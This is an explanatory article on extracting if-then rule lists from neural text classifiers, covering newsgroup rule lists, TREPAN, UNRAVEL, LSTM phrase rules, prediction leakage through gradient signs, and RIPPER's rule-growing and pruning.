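# Explaining a neural text classifier with extracted if-then rules: coverage, accuracy and trustworthiness

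## What it means to explain a text classifier with rules

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or ordinary mail, favourable or unfavourable reviews, or one of several topics. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a great many numerical weights. Anyone with access can inspect the trained weights, but they can learn almost nothing from them about why the network assigned a particular document to its class.

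Rule extraction applies a second procedure to a trained network, searching for statements of the form "if the document contains this word and lacks that one, the network predicts this class". *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) still quoted this definition twenty years later. The two requirements conflict, because a set of ten short rules is easy to read but will miss much of what the network does. Capturing most of that behaviour might take ten thousand rules, which nobody would read.

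### A network that sorts newsgroup posts

*Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) gives an example small enough to follow in full. It uses posts about space, medicine, electronics and cryptography from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to internet discussion groups. Each of the four topics has about 535 training posts and 395 test posts. The network takes each post as input in the form of 30,346 numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. Each number reflects how often that word occurs in the post, with less weight for words that occur in many posts. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units, with roughly three million weights in total, and outputs a probability for each topic. On the test posts, its F-score is 0.82 out of 1, a measure that penalises both wrong assignments to a class and missed members of it.

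From this network Sushil and colleagues extracted a separate list of rules for each topic. The electronics list has fifteen rules and a final "else". Four of its lines, in order, are:

```
if       just = -1 and use = 1      then electronics   (24/24)
else if  circuit = 1                then electronics   (32/32)
else if  radio = 1 and shack = 1    then electronics   (9/9)
else                                     others        (1134/1281)
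```

The condition "circuit = 1" means that the word *circuit* occurs in the post and pushes the network towards the class it predicts. A value of -1 means that the word occurs but pushes the network away from that class, and 0 means that the word is absent. The sign comes from a gradient. The numbers in brackets count test posts. 32 posts reached the *circuit* rule and satisfied it, and the network had put all 32 in electronics.

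### Rules, lists and sets

A condition is a test that a document passes or fails, and a rule is one or more conditions joined by "and", followed by a predicted class. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a rule counts as an explanation only if the model always gives the stated output when the conditions hold. Some of the newsgroup rules don't meet this standard. For example, one of the longer electronics rules holds for 36 posts out of 43. Sushil and colleagues accept exceptions and report how many there are.

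The first matching rule in a rule list decides a document's class, and a document that matches no rule gets the class of the default rule, the "else" at the end. In the electronics list, the default rule assigns 1,281 posts to "others", but the network classified 147 of them as electronics. Those 147 are over a third of the posts the network classified as electronics, and the list doesn't explain why they were classified that way.

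Order also makes late rules hard to read on their own. One rule for the space topic is "idea = 1 and probably = -1", which makes little sense as a description of posts about space. It is twelfth in its list, after rules for *space*, *orbit*, *nasa*, *moon* and seven other words, and it applies to only three posts, which none of the earlier rules matched. An unordered rule set avoids this problem because each rule states all of its conditions. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) favors such sets because a person can read, check or edit one rule without revisiting the rest. The drawback is that two rules with different classes may match the same document. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) treat this "negative overlap" as a known fault, along with redundant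 rules and conditions, and conclude that widely used rule learners produce models with one or more of these faults.

Sushil and colleagues took an intermediate approach, using a separate list of rules for each topic, with order still mattering within each list. Each list distinguishes its topic from the other three, so a reader interested in cryptography need not read the medicine rules first. A post can match rules in two lists, or in none.

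A collection of rules, whatever its form, is a surrogate, meaning a simpler model fitted to the network's predictions to explain them. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because it is made after training and leaves the network unchanged. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call such methods "passive", in contrast to methods that alter the network or its training to make the network easier to understand. The newsgroup lists are global explanations, since they describe the network over a whole body of texts. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the network assigned a particular post to medicine. Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree and place rules that hold for a group of similar inputs between local and global. Older papers can be confusing because Craven used "local" for methods that describe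 a network one unit at a time.

### Why the rules follow the network and not the labels

An ordinary rule learner learns from documents labelled with their true classes. To extract rules from a network, the same learner uses the same documents but takes the network's predictions as the labels, which changes what counts as an error. Suppose a post in the cryptography group describes the circuit inside an encryption device, and the network wrongly classifies it as electronics. With true labels, the post is a counterexample to the rule "circuit = 1, therefore electronics". With the network's predictions as labels, the post supports the rule, because the rule correctly predicts the network's output. A surrogate that corrected the network's mistake would match the true classes better but describe the network less accurately.

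Readers of an explanation are often looking for the classifier's mistakes. Sushil and colleagues cite a medical system, discussed by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. Anyone who planned to send patients home on the system's advice would need to see that rule as the system learned it. The newsgroup lists have milder oddities, rules that nobody would use to define the subject. The network assigned all 13 posts matching "Photography = 1" to medicine, presumably because of some discussion thread in the medical group, and all 4 posts containing the string *18084tm* to space.

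Sushil and colleagues also fitted rules to the true labels of the training posts, to show which associations to expect from the data. For electronics, this list opens with *circuit* (53/55), followed by *electronics*, *power*, *voltage* and *motorola*. The list fitted to the network's predictions opens with *just* and *use*. This comparison can't establish that the network relies on small function words where the data point to content words, because the lists differ in more than their target. The label list comes from training posts and records only whether a word is present, so it could not contain a -1 condition. The prediction list comes from test posts and uses the gradient signs. When Sushil and colleagues applied gradient signs to the training posts and again fitted the true labels, *circuit* again came first (53/53), and three rules matched the original label list exactly. A clean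 test would use the same documents and conditions and change only the target from labels to predictions.

### What a ranked list of words leaves out

The more common way to explain a text model is to score each word's importance, then list the top-ranked words or colour the words in the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an explanation is incomplete, because a person has to look at the highlighted parts and supply the sentence "the model predicted this because of that". The ranking doesn't show which words act together, or for which class.

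*Radio* and *shack* show the first gap. Listed separately in a ranking, they suggest broadcasting and a small hut, but paired in one rule they are recognisably the American electronics shop. Another electronics rule requires *thanks* and *advance* to be present and *people* to be absent (12/14), which looks like the closing formula of somebody asking for help with a device. *Key* shows the second gap. Its presence, together with the absence of *care*, leads to cryptography in 49 of 54 posts, while its absence is one of nine conditions in a long electronics rule that also requires *medication* to be absent. A ranking would show only that *key* matters. Sushil and colleagues read the long rule as evidence that the network works partly by elimination, ruling out medicine and cryptography to arrive at electronics. That may be right, but a rule learner also adds "absent" conditions to exclude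 exceptions from a rule that is too broad, and the finished rule looks the same in both cases.

### Reading the weights or only the answers

Rule extraction is older than modern text networks, and its vocabulary comes from a time when networks were small. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, set out the classification that later reviews follow. Its best-known part groups methods by how much they use the network's internals. Decompositional methods examine the weights or hidden units, pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs, and eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

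Craven illustrates decomposition with a toy network of five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4. Its output switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 9. Inputs 1 and 2 together give 10, which is enough, but adding input 5 lowers the total to 6. So "input 1 and input 2 and not input 5" is a valid rule, and dropping any of its three conditions makes it invalid. If a network has hidden layers, the method extracts such rules for each hidden unit and then combines them into rules for the whole network.

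The difficulty is the number of candidate rules. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow 3<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. That is 243 for the toy network and a number with more than 14,000 digits for the 30,346 words of the newsgroup network. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 method is among the earliest, limited the number of conditions per rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training examples. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, started from networks built around existing rules about a subject. In later work they grouped similar weights and looked for rules of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". Many decompositional methods also assume that a hidden unit is either on or off. Craven objected that units in trained networks often take graded values, and that one meaningful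 feature is often spread over many units, so that unit-by-unit rules can match the network's connections and still be hard to understand.

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom can be rewritten as a rule. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree by extending the unfinished branch with the most to gain, measured as the share of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples further down the tree, so TREPAN generates new ones by drawing each feature at random within the limits set by the tests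 above, and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four data sets, none of them text. On heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, the tree TREPAN extracted from it 81.8%, and a standard tree trained on the true labels 71.0%. The extracted tree beat the standard tree on all four sets, so a description fitted to a network's predictions can pick up some of the network's skill along with its errors. An extracted tree can still be more accurate than it is faithful to the network. On a set of DNA sequences, it matched the true labels on 87.6% of test cases but the network on only 85.7%, the lowest agreement with the network among the four data sets.

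TREPAN uses only a classifier's predictions, so it works on any classifier, with any number of layers. The newsgroup method is closer to the mixed group because it learns rules from predictions but uses gradients through the network to build the conditions.

### What changes when the input is text

For a long time, little of this work covered large networks, let alone networks for language. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) noted that most techniques had dealt with feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. DeepRED was the only one of the fourteen algorithms in Hailesilassie's comparison table that was for deep networks. Methods for text appeared at about this time and ran into difficulties that do not arise with a table of patient records.

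The most obvious difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. The largest input in the TREPAN experiments had 64 features, and the newsgroup network has several hundred times as many. Most words are also rare, so many rules cover few documents. Half of the twenty rules for the space topic cover four posts or fewer. Generating extra examples helps less than it did for TREPAN, because words drawn independently of one another do not make a plausible post, and the network's output on a random bag of words may be a poor guide to how it treats real posts.

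A rule whose conditions are joined by "and" also ignores word order. It treats "not good, but moving" and "good, but not moving" the same because they contain the same words, although they express different opinions of a film. This doesn't matter for the newsgroup network, whose input already ignores order, but a recurrent network reads words in sequence and can respond to the difference. Murdoch and Szlam, in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017), therefore extracted phrases of one to five words from a recurrent network trained on reviews, and built a classifier from the phrases to approximate the network. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) uses conditions based on skipgrams, which are sequences of up to four words in order, with at most two words skipped.

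Phrases help with negation when "not" is near the word it reverses, but they help less when a whole clause reverses the one before it. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, single out negation and contrast as reasons to view sentiment analysis as a series of steps. In the newsgroup rules, *don't* appears only as the fragment *don*, without what it negated.

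Some of what a text conveys is not in any single word or short phrase. A complaint can be polite throughout, and a post can be plainly about electronics without using any term from the list. A condition on a number is easy to state, such as a credit score of at least 600, but *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* acknowledges that it is much less clear what kind of condition suits text. *J-Miner* (2026) looks for suitable conditions inside a language model trained further for classification. Its rules test yes-or-no readings of the model's hidden states, each named with a vocabulary word that need not appear in the document.

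## Turning documents into conditions

A rule learner works from a table with one row per document and one column per feature, and each condition in a rule tests one of those columns. If the columns record only which words occur, for example, no rule can test for word order, even if the network depends on it.

### Word presence and word weights

The simplest column holds 1 if a word occurs in the document and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone can check a condition on such a column by reading the document. The newsgroup network takes TF-IDF weights (term frequency multiplied by inverse document frequency) as input. A learner could test these weights directly, with conditions such as "circuit is at least 0.13". A reader would need word counts for the whole collection to check that condition. Sushil and colleagues avoided such conditions because they are hard to read.

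Presence and TF-IDF columns also describe only the document. Suppose two networks classify every post identically, but one relies on *circuit* and the other on *voltage*. A learner given presence columns and either network's predictions would produce the same rules. The same three researchers object in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* that a rule model fitted to the original text may reproduce the network's outputs in a different way.

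The number of possible combinations is a further obstacle. A vocabulary of 30,346 words allows about 460 million pairs and 4.7 trillion triples, even before counting conditions that require a word to be absent. Practical learners add one condition at a time instead of trying every combination, but they still have to compare thousands of columns at each step. When Sushil and colleagues fitted rules to the presence or absence of frequent phrases, the learner failed to finish in several weeks on two of their data sets. A search that finished could still produce misleading rules, because the newsgroup test set has only about 1,580 posts and many of the 460 million pairs will match the network's predictions by chance.

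### Reducing each word to a sign

The 2018 newsgroup method deals with both problems by using the network to build the columns. It starts from the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. For each post, Sushil and colleagues ran the network, noted the class *m* with the highest output, and computed the gradient of that output for every word *k*:

```
S_k = ∂o_m / ∂i_k
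```

Here *o_m* is the output for the predicted class and *i_k* is the word's TF-IDF weight. They multiplied each gradient by the word's weight and kept only the sign of the product. Suppose the network predicts electronics for a post in which *radio* has weight 0.2 and gradient 0.5, *people* has weight 0.1 and gradient -0.3, and *orbit* does not occur. The products are 0.1, -0.03 and 0, so the table entries are 1, -1 and 0. TF-IDF weights are never negative, so the entry for a word that occurs is the sign of its gradient.

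This step makes the conditions short, but it discards all magnitudes. A word that barely affects the output gets the same 1 as the word that decides it, and one mention counts the same as ten. Sushil and colleagues describe -1 as a high negative correlation with the class, but the sign doesn't indicate how strong the relationship is. The gradient also measures the effect of a slight change in a word's weight, which in a network with hidden layers can differ from the effect of deleting the word.

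A value of 0, as in "key = 0", can mean either that the word is absent, which makes the product zero whatever the gradient is, or that the word is present but its gradient is exactly zero, so a slight change in its weight has no effect on the output. Sushil and colleagues checked the test posts and found a zero gradient for only one word in one post, and no rule used that word. In the published lists, 0 therefore means that the word is absent from the cleaned text, from which they had removed headers, signatures, quoted passages and common function words. A post that quotes somebody else's question about a circuit can still have "circuit = 0".

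They then cut the 30,346 columns to 1,000, which leaves 499,500 possible pairs. They tried two ways of choosing the words:

- **Mutual information** measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it compares each word's sign with the true topic of the training posts.
- **Sensitivity analysis** uses only the gradients. For each word and each of the four outputs, it takes the root mean square of the gradient over all posts, so that pushes in opposite directions don't cancel, and then keeps the largest of the four values.

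The choice between mutual information and sensitivity analysis made little difference to the results, and both electronics lists start with the same rule on *just* and *use*. In principle, though, mutual information relies on the true labels, while the explanation is supposed to follow the network. It could discard a word that the network mistakenly relies on, because such a word may have little connection with the true topics. Sensitivity analysis avoids this, but it can favour a rare word with a large gradient over a common word that affects many more posts.

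### From single words to skipgrams

The sign method needs one input number per word, which most later text networks don't have. They represent each word as an embedding, a list of perhaps 50 or 300 numbers that the network learns or takes from another model. The gradient then gives one value for each number in the list, and a reader can't interpret any of those numbers. In 2020 Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans extended their method to such networks under the name UNRAVEL. They later presented it at a workshop on biomedical language processing, in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (2021).

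UNRAVEL has to pool the gradients into one score per word. The 2020 paper compares three ways of doing so:

```
sum of squares:  Σ grad²
sum:             Σ grad
dot product:     Σ (embedding × grad)
```

The paper labels the sum of squares "L2 norm", although its formula has no square root. This score can't be negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a word's effect. The sum and the dot product do, but their signs can disagree. For a word with embedding (1, -2) and gradient (0.5, 0.4), the sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the dot product is 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3. The dot product is more similar to the newsgroup method, because both multiply the gradient by the input.

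To compare the three, Sushil and colleagues built a set of artificial medical records in which they knew which words mattered. Each of 50,000 records combined 17 sentences from real hospital notes: one about infection, six about signs of inflammation such as hyperglycaemia or altered mental status, and ten others. Another 20,000 records contained none of the infection or inflammation keywords. A record counted as septic if its infection term and at least two of its inflammation terms were not negated. The words that mattered were the keywords and any words negating them. For a record with *k* such words, the researchers counted how many were among the *k* words with the largest absolute scores.

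They trained several LSTMs on these records. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward in a list of numbers called the cell state. The table gives the average percentage of known important words that each pooling method recovered.

| Network | Task accuracy | Sum of squares | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, 50-number embeddings | 95.5% | 23.7 | 21.5 | 35.4 |
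| 50 hidden units, 100-number embeddings | 92.0% | 38.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| 50 hidden units, 50-number embeddings | 92.4% | 26.5 | 25.1 | 36.1 |

The dot product did best on every network, but even its best result missed about half of the words. Some of those misses may not be errors. In "no signs of infection", the list of important words includes *no*, *signs* and *of*, though a network could use only *no* and *infection*. The list also omits punctuation, which helps mark where a negation ends.

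These percentages don't measure whether the signs are correct, because the ranking ignores them. The evidence on signs comes from one record, which the network correctly classified as non-septic. The dot product gave positive scores to *negative* and *infection*, from a phrase ruling out infection, and negative scores to *altered mental status* and *hyperglycemia*. The sum gave counter-intuitive signs. This is a reasonable basis for preferring the dot product, but one record is weak evidence for a method whose rules depend on the signs.

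Each of UNRAVEL's conditions concerns a skipgram, a sequence of words that can skip up to two words of the text. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, in *Rule induction for global explanation of neural classifiers*, give the example "no of infection", from the sentence "no signs of infection found". If this limit applies to the skipgram as a whole, up to twenty skipgrams can start at each word of a text. UNRAVEL scores each skipgram by the average of its words' scores, keeps the 50 strongest in each document, and then keeps the 5,000 with the highest totals over the training set. It replaces the scores with five levels: ++ and + for a strong or weak push towards the predicted class, -- and - for a strong or weak push away from it, and 0 for a skipgram that is absent.

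Skipgrams restore some word order, which helps capture negation. However, averaging word scores lets one strong word raise the score of every skipgram that contains it. The leading rule for septic records has conditions on "or of infection", "of infection in the" and "fungal infection other", which look more like fragments around the word *infection* than separate patterns. Words that push the prediction in opposite directions may also average to near zero, even if the phrase they form is very important.

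### Phrases that need no network

In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam used an LSTM to choose phrases but not to apply the finished rules.

Their word scores come from the LSTM's own arithmetic. As the network reads word *j*, the cell state changes from *c*<sub>*j*-1</sub> to *c*<sub>*j*</sub>. The contribution of word *j* to class *i* is

```
β_ij = exp( W_i · ( o_T ⊙ ( tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_(j−1)) ) ) )
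```

where *W_i* holds the output weights for the class, *o_T* is a filter that the LSTM applies at the last word, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. When one multiplies the contributions of all the words, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the exponential of the class's final score. The network divides this by the sum of the same quantity over all classes to get the class's probability. A contribution of 1 has no effect, and anything higher favours the class. The weak point is that an LSTM can forget. A word may change the cell state a great deal and have no influence left by the end of the document. Murdoch and Szlam therefore also tried a version that scales down each word's contribution by however much the network later forgets.

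Only runs of consecutive words that each contribute more than 1.1 to some class are candidate phrases. A phrase's contribution to a class is the product of its words' contributions, averaged over every place where the phrase occurs. Its score is the average for one class divided by the average for the other. The rule-based classifier searches for the ranked phrases in order by plain string matching and returns the class of the first one it finds. Phrases for negative restaurant reviews on Yelp include "never go back there" and "not worth the money". For questions about films, phrases can also contain a slot that any name can fill, as in "written by" followed by a name.

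On Yelp, the best phrase list classified 86.5% of test reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM and 65.0% for phrases chosen by gradient scores. These figures measure task accuracy, and don't directly measure agreement with the LSTM. A condition that checks only for a phrase can misclassify a review because it ignores the surrounding text. "Witty dialogue" led to a positive label for a review complaining about how a film treated its witty dialogue, and "mess" led to a negative label for a film that the reviewer called gorgeous and mind-blowing. The LSTM classified both reviews correctly.

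UNRAVEL can combine several phrases in one rule and require others to be absent, so it can describe interactions that a single phrase can't. But readers can't check its rules just by searching the review, as they could for a phrase like "witty dialogue". They have to compute a gradient to tell whether a condition such as "dull = ++" holds.

### When a condition contains the prediction

Both gradient methods have a more serious weakness, which comes from their need for the network. They take the gradient of the class that the network predicts for each document, so the value of a condition depends on the prediction that the rule is meant to explain.

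For example, a model with a two-word vocabulary adds 2 for each *good*, subtracts 3 for each *dull*, and predicts positive if the total is above zero. It outputs a probability for each class, and the two add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

| Document | Total | Prediction | Sign of *good* | Sign of *dull* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | positive | 1 | 0 |
| dull | -3 | negative | 0 | 1 |
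| good dull | -1 | negative | -1 | 1 |
| good good dull | 1 | positive | 1 | -1 |

*Good* has the same weight in every document and always favours a positive prediction. Its sign changes because the method measures it relative to the predicted class, so the rule "good = -1, therefore negative" is correct for every document it covers. The rule would be just as correct if *good* had a weight of 0.001, which means that a word with almost no influence can yield a perfect rule. With plain word presence, the rule "good is present, therefore positive" fails on "good dull". This failure is informative because it shows that *good* alone does not determine the prediction.

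With four topics the effect is weaker. A -1 shows only that the word pushes away from the predicted topic, which may leave several topics possible. "Program = -1" leads to electronics in only 10 of 15 posts. Conditions that require a word to be absent avoid the problem, since absence doesn't depend on the prediction. Still, a learner that looks for precise rules with many matches may favor common words that lean slightly towards some class. That could be why *just* and *use* head the electronics list, though Sushil and colleagues instead explain that such words are often important to the network.

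This is an inference from the published definitions. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 paper raises it, but some of the published counts fit it. The clearest examples are the counts for the three electronics rules that Sushil and colleagues found both with word presence and with signs when they fitted rules to the true labels. For these rules, they took the signs from the gradient of each post's true class.

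| Rule | With word presence | With gradient signs |
|---|---|---|
| circuit = 1 | 53/55 | 53/53 |
| people = 0 and electronics = 1 | 31/34 | 27/28 |
| people = 0 and motorola = 1 | 16/19 | 16/16 |

The exceptions fall from eight to one. The *circuit* rule is the easiest to compare because it comes first in both lists, so no earlier rule can have removed any posts. Two training posts contain *circuit* but belong to another topic. In those posts, *circuit* presumably counted against the true topic, so its sign became -1 and the rule no longer covered them. Overall, the rules with signs had a 2% higher F-score. Sushil and colleagues suggest that the network's ability to generalise helped the rule learner, but signs computed from the correct answer would also raise the score.

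UNRAVEL's medical rules raise the same suspicion. Every artificial record with keywords has a sentence about altered mental status and another about hyperglycaemia, whether or not the record is septic, so the presence of these words can't separate the two classes within that group, but their levels can. The words had negative scores in the non-septic record described above, while the leading septic rule requires "altered = ++" and "hyperglycemia = ++" and covers 17,466 training records without an exception. That rule also requires phrases such as "no infection" to be absent, which is real information about the text, so the leak can't fully explain the rule's success. More strikingly, two rules reproduced one network's test predictions with an F-score of 99.97%, even when the conditions used only single words. The labels depend on which terms are negated, which the presence of single words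 can't show. The gradients must therefore carry into the rules either the network's reading of the negation, as Sushil and colleagues claim, or its prediction.

A closely related problem arises in feature attribution, which scores inputs by importance. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that scores computed for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. In their example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician has time to read only the highlighted parts of the patient's notes. Highlighting computed for the predicted class can leave out passages that count against death, which could also affect how the clinician treats the patient. They also prove that scores based on the prediction can't, on average, leak the *true* label beyond what the full input contains. This result doesn't help much with extracted rules,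 because the rules have to match the prediction, which the scores can still leak.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an extreme version, an explainer that highlights a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. Anyone who knows the code can recover the prediction from the highlighted mark, even though the mark is no evidence about the text. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a system trained to select informative features can end up doing this with a single feature per example. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition, calling an explanation "encoding" if the choice of which inputs to show predicts the label even after accounting for their values. They imagine a diagnostic tool that displays a patient's height when pneumonia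 is likely and hair colour when it isn't.

The definition is about selections, so it doesn't apply word for word to signs, but the parallel is close. Even when a reader already knows that *good* occurs, its sign reveals the prediction. The sign also reveals that something else in the document outweighed *good*. This resembles what *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls feature leakage, the disclosure of features that the explanation doesn't show.

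The obvious test is to use the same class for every document. The newsgroup method already makes a separate list for each topic, so the electronics list could use the gradient of the electronics output for every post, whatever class the network predicts. Jethani and colleagues consider a fixed class appropriate when the aim is to learn what raises or lowers the probability of that class. With a fixed class, *good* would have the sign 1 wherever it occurs in the two-word model.

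With more than two classes, the gradient would also have to be taken of the class's raw score instead of its probability. Otherwise, the sign would still reveal the network's prediction, even with the class fixed. Suppose a word adds 1 to the score for electronics, 2 to medicine and nothing to space. In a post that the network confidently assigns to medicine, the word lowers the probability of electronics, because medicine gains more. In one confidently assigned to space, the same word raises the probability of electronics.

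A full comparison would use the same posts, 1,000 words and predictions with three sets of columns: signs for the predicted class, signs for a fixed class, and plain presence. It would need many runs, since the rule lists vary with the learner's random seed. If the rules match the network much better with predicted-class signs than with fixed-class signs, the leak is responsible for much of the published agreement. If fixed-class signs still do clearly better than plain presence, the gradients add real information about how the network uses its words.

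## Learning the rule list from the network's predictions

Once every document has a row of conditions and a recorded prediction from the network, an ordinary rule learner can learn the rule list from them. Sushil and colleagues used existing learners, RIPPER for the newsgroup network in 2018 and PART for UNRAVEL in 2020.

Since the network supplies the targets, the rules can be learned from any collection of similar documents, labeled or not, but the choice of documents affects the rules. A network often makes few mistakes on the documents it was trained on, so rules fitted to its predictions there will look much like rules fitted to the true labels. Rules meant to expose the network's mistakes have to be learned from documents that it sometimes misclassifies.

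### Growing a rule by information gain

In *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, Cohen (1995) designed RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction) for large, noisy data sets, and 13 of his 37 test problems were text categorisation. RIPPER works on one class at a time. For electronics, the posts the network classified as electronics are the positives, and all other posts are negatives. RIPPER randomly assigns two thirds of the posts to a growing set and the rest to a pruning set.

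A new rule starts with no conditions, so it covers every post in the growing set. RIPPER tries every condition it could add and picks the one with the highest information gain:

```
gain = p × ( log2(p/t) − log2(P/T) )
```

The rule covers *T* posts, *P* of them positive, before the condition is added, and *t* posts, *p* of them positive, afterwards. The measure comes from an older learner called FOIL, and *Induction of Logic Programs* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) explains it in bits. Learning that a covered post is positive gives −log2(*P*/*T*) bits of information, which is a lot when positives are rare and nothing when every covered post is positive. The gain is the drop in this figure after the condition is added, multiplied by *p*. A condition therefore scores well if it removes negatives without losing many positives.

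Take an invented growing set of ten posts, with three columns that record whether a word is present.

| Post | *circuit* | *power* | *people* | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | electronics |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | electronics |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | electronics |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | electronics |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | electronics |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | other |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |
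| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | other |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | other |

The empty rule covers five positives among ten posts, so log2(*P*/*T*) is log2(0.5), or -1. Three of the six possible conditions have a positive gain:

| Condition | Posts covered | In electronics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| power = 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 × (−0.32 + 1) = 2.71 |
| circuit = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 × (0 + 1) = 2.00 |
| people = 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 × (−0.58 + 1) = 1.66 |

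RIPPER adds "power = 1". *Circuit* has no exceptions but covers only two posts, and the gain formula gives more weight to the two extra positives under *power* than to its one error. The rule now covers posts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Adding "people = 0" would keep three positives and remove the only negative, for a gain of 0.97, compared with 0.64 for adding "circuit = 1". RIPPER therefore extends the rule to "power = 1 and people = 0" and stops growing it because it covers no negatives.

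The search is greedy, so it picks the best single condition at each step and never tries pairs. This can be a handicap with language. Suppose four reviews read "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", and the network calls only the first and last positive. For each of the words *good*, *bad* and *not*, half of the reviews containing it are positive, and so are half of those without it. Every condition therefore has a gain of zero, and the learner has no basis for choosing its first one, even though the rule "good = 1 and not = 0" makes no mistakes. A column for the phrase "not good" would help, which is an argument for skipgrams apart from readability.

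### Pruning, removing and stopping

A rule grown until it has no exceptions will often include conditions that fit only by accident. RIPPER therefore tests shorter versions on the pruning set. It may delete any run of conditions from the end of the rule, and it keeps the version with the highest value of

```
(p − n) / (p + n)
```

where *p* and *n* are the positives and negatives that the rule covers in the pruning set. Suppose "power = 1 and people = 0" covers two positives and one negative there, for a score of 0.33, while "power = 1" alone covers five positives and one negative, for 0.67. RIPPER deletes the condition on *people*. It can't delete *power* and keep *people*, because it cuts only from the end.

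Cohen chose this score after finding that the one used by IREP, the learner he was improving, ranked a rule covering 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above one covering 1,000 positives and a single negative. The new score gives them 0.33 and 0.998 respectively. It has a weakness when most words are rare, because a rule that covers only one post, correctly, scores a perfect 1 and ranks above a rule that is right on 90 posts out of 95. The newsgroup experiment ran the version of RIPPER in Weka, a free machine-learning toolkit. According to Weka's *Class JRip*, that version uses (*p* + 1)/(*p* + *n* + 2) instead, which gives the one-post rule 0.67 and the larger rule 0.94.

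After pruning, RIPPER adds the rule to the list and removes every post the rule covers, including those it misclassifies. It then grows the next rule on the remaining posts. If two words nearly always occur together, the rule for one removes most of the posts that could have supported a rule for the other, so the second word may never appear in the list. Sushil and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores it.

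Cohen's first implementation of IREP stopped adding rules as soon as a new rule was wrong on more than half of the pruning examples it covered. Cohen found that this often ended the list too soon, because a rule that covers only a few pruning examples can fail the test by chance. His replacement uses the description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the rules and the exceptions to them. A useful rule takes some bits to state but saves more by leaving fewer exceptions to list. RIPPER stops when the description length is more than 64 bits above its lowest value so far, or when no positive examples remain.

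Long rules add many bits to the same count. The newsgroup table has 1,000 columns with three possible values each, which gives 3,000 possible conditions. By Cohen's formula, naming one condition takes about 13 bits and naming nine takes about 88. He halves these figures to allow for redundancy between columns, and adds a little for stating the number of conditions. A nine-condition rule is therefore worth adding only if it saves roughly 44 bits on exceptions.

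Weka's version applies the description length but also keeps the 50% test, unless the user switches that test off. Sushil and colleagues say their rule learning ended at the 50% test. Since so many rules cover only a few posts, the test may partly explain why the electronics list leaves 147 of the network's electronics posts to the default rule.

RIPPER finishes by revising its rules one at a time. For each rule, it grows two alternatives, one from scratch and one by adding conditions to the existing rule, and prunes both based on the errors of the whole list. It keeps whichever of the three versions gives the shortest description length. After revising all the rules, it adds more if any positives are still uncovered. Weka makes two such passes by default. A rule's final conditions may therefore depend on the other rules in the list as well as on the posts it covers.

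### Why the largest class gets only an "else"

With more than two classes, RIPPER starts with the rarest. It learns rules that separate that class from all the others, removes the posts those rules cover, and moves on to the next rarest. The most common class becomes the default, so RIPPER learns no rules for it.

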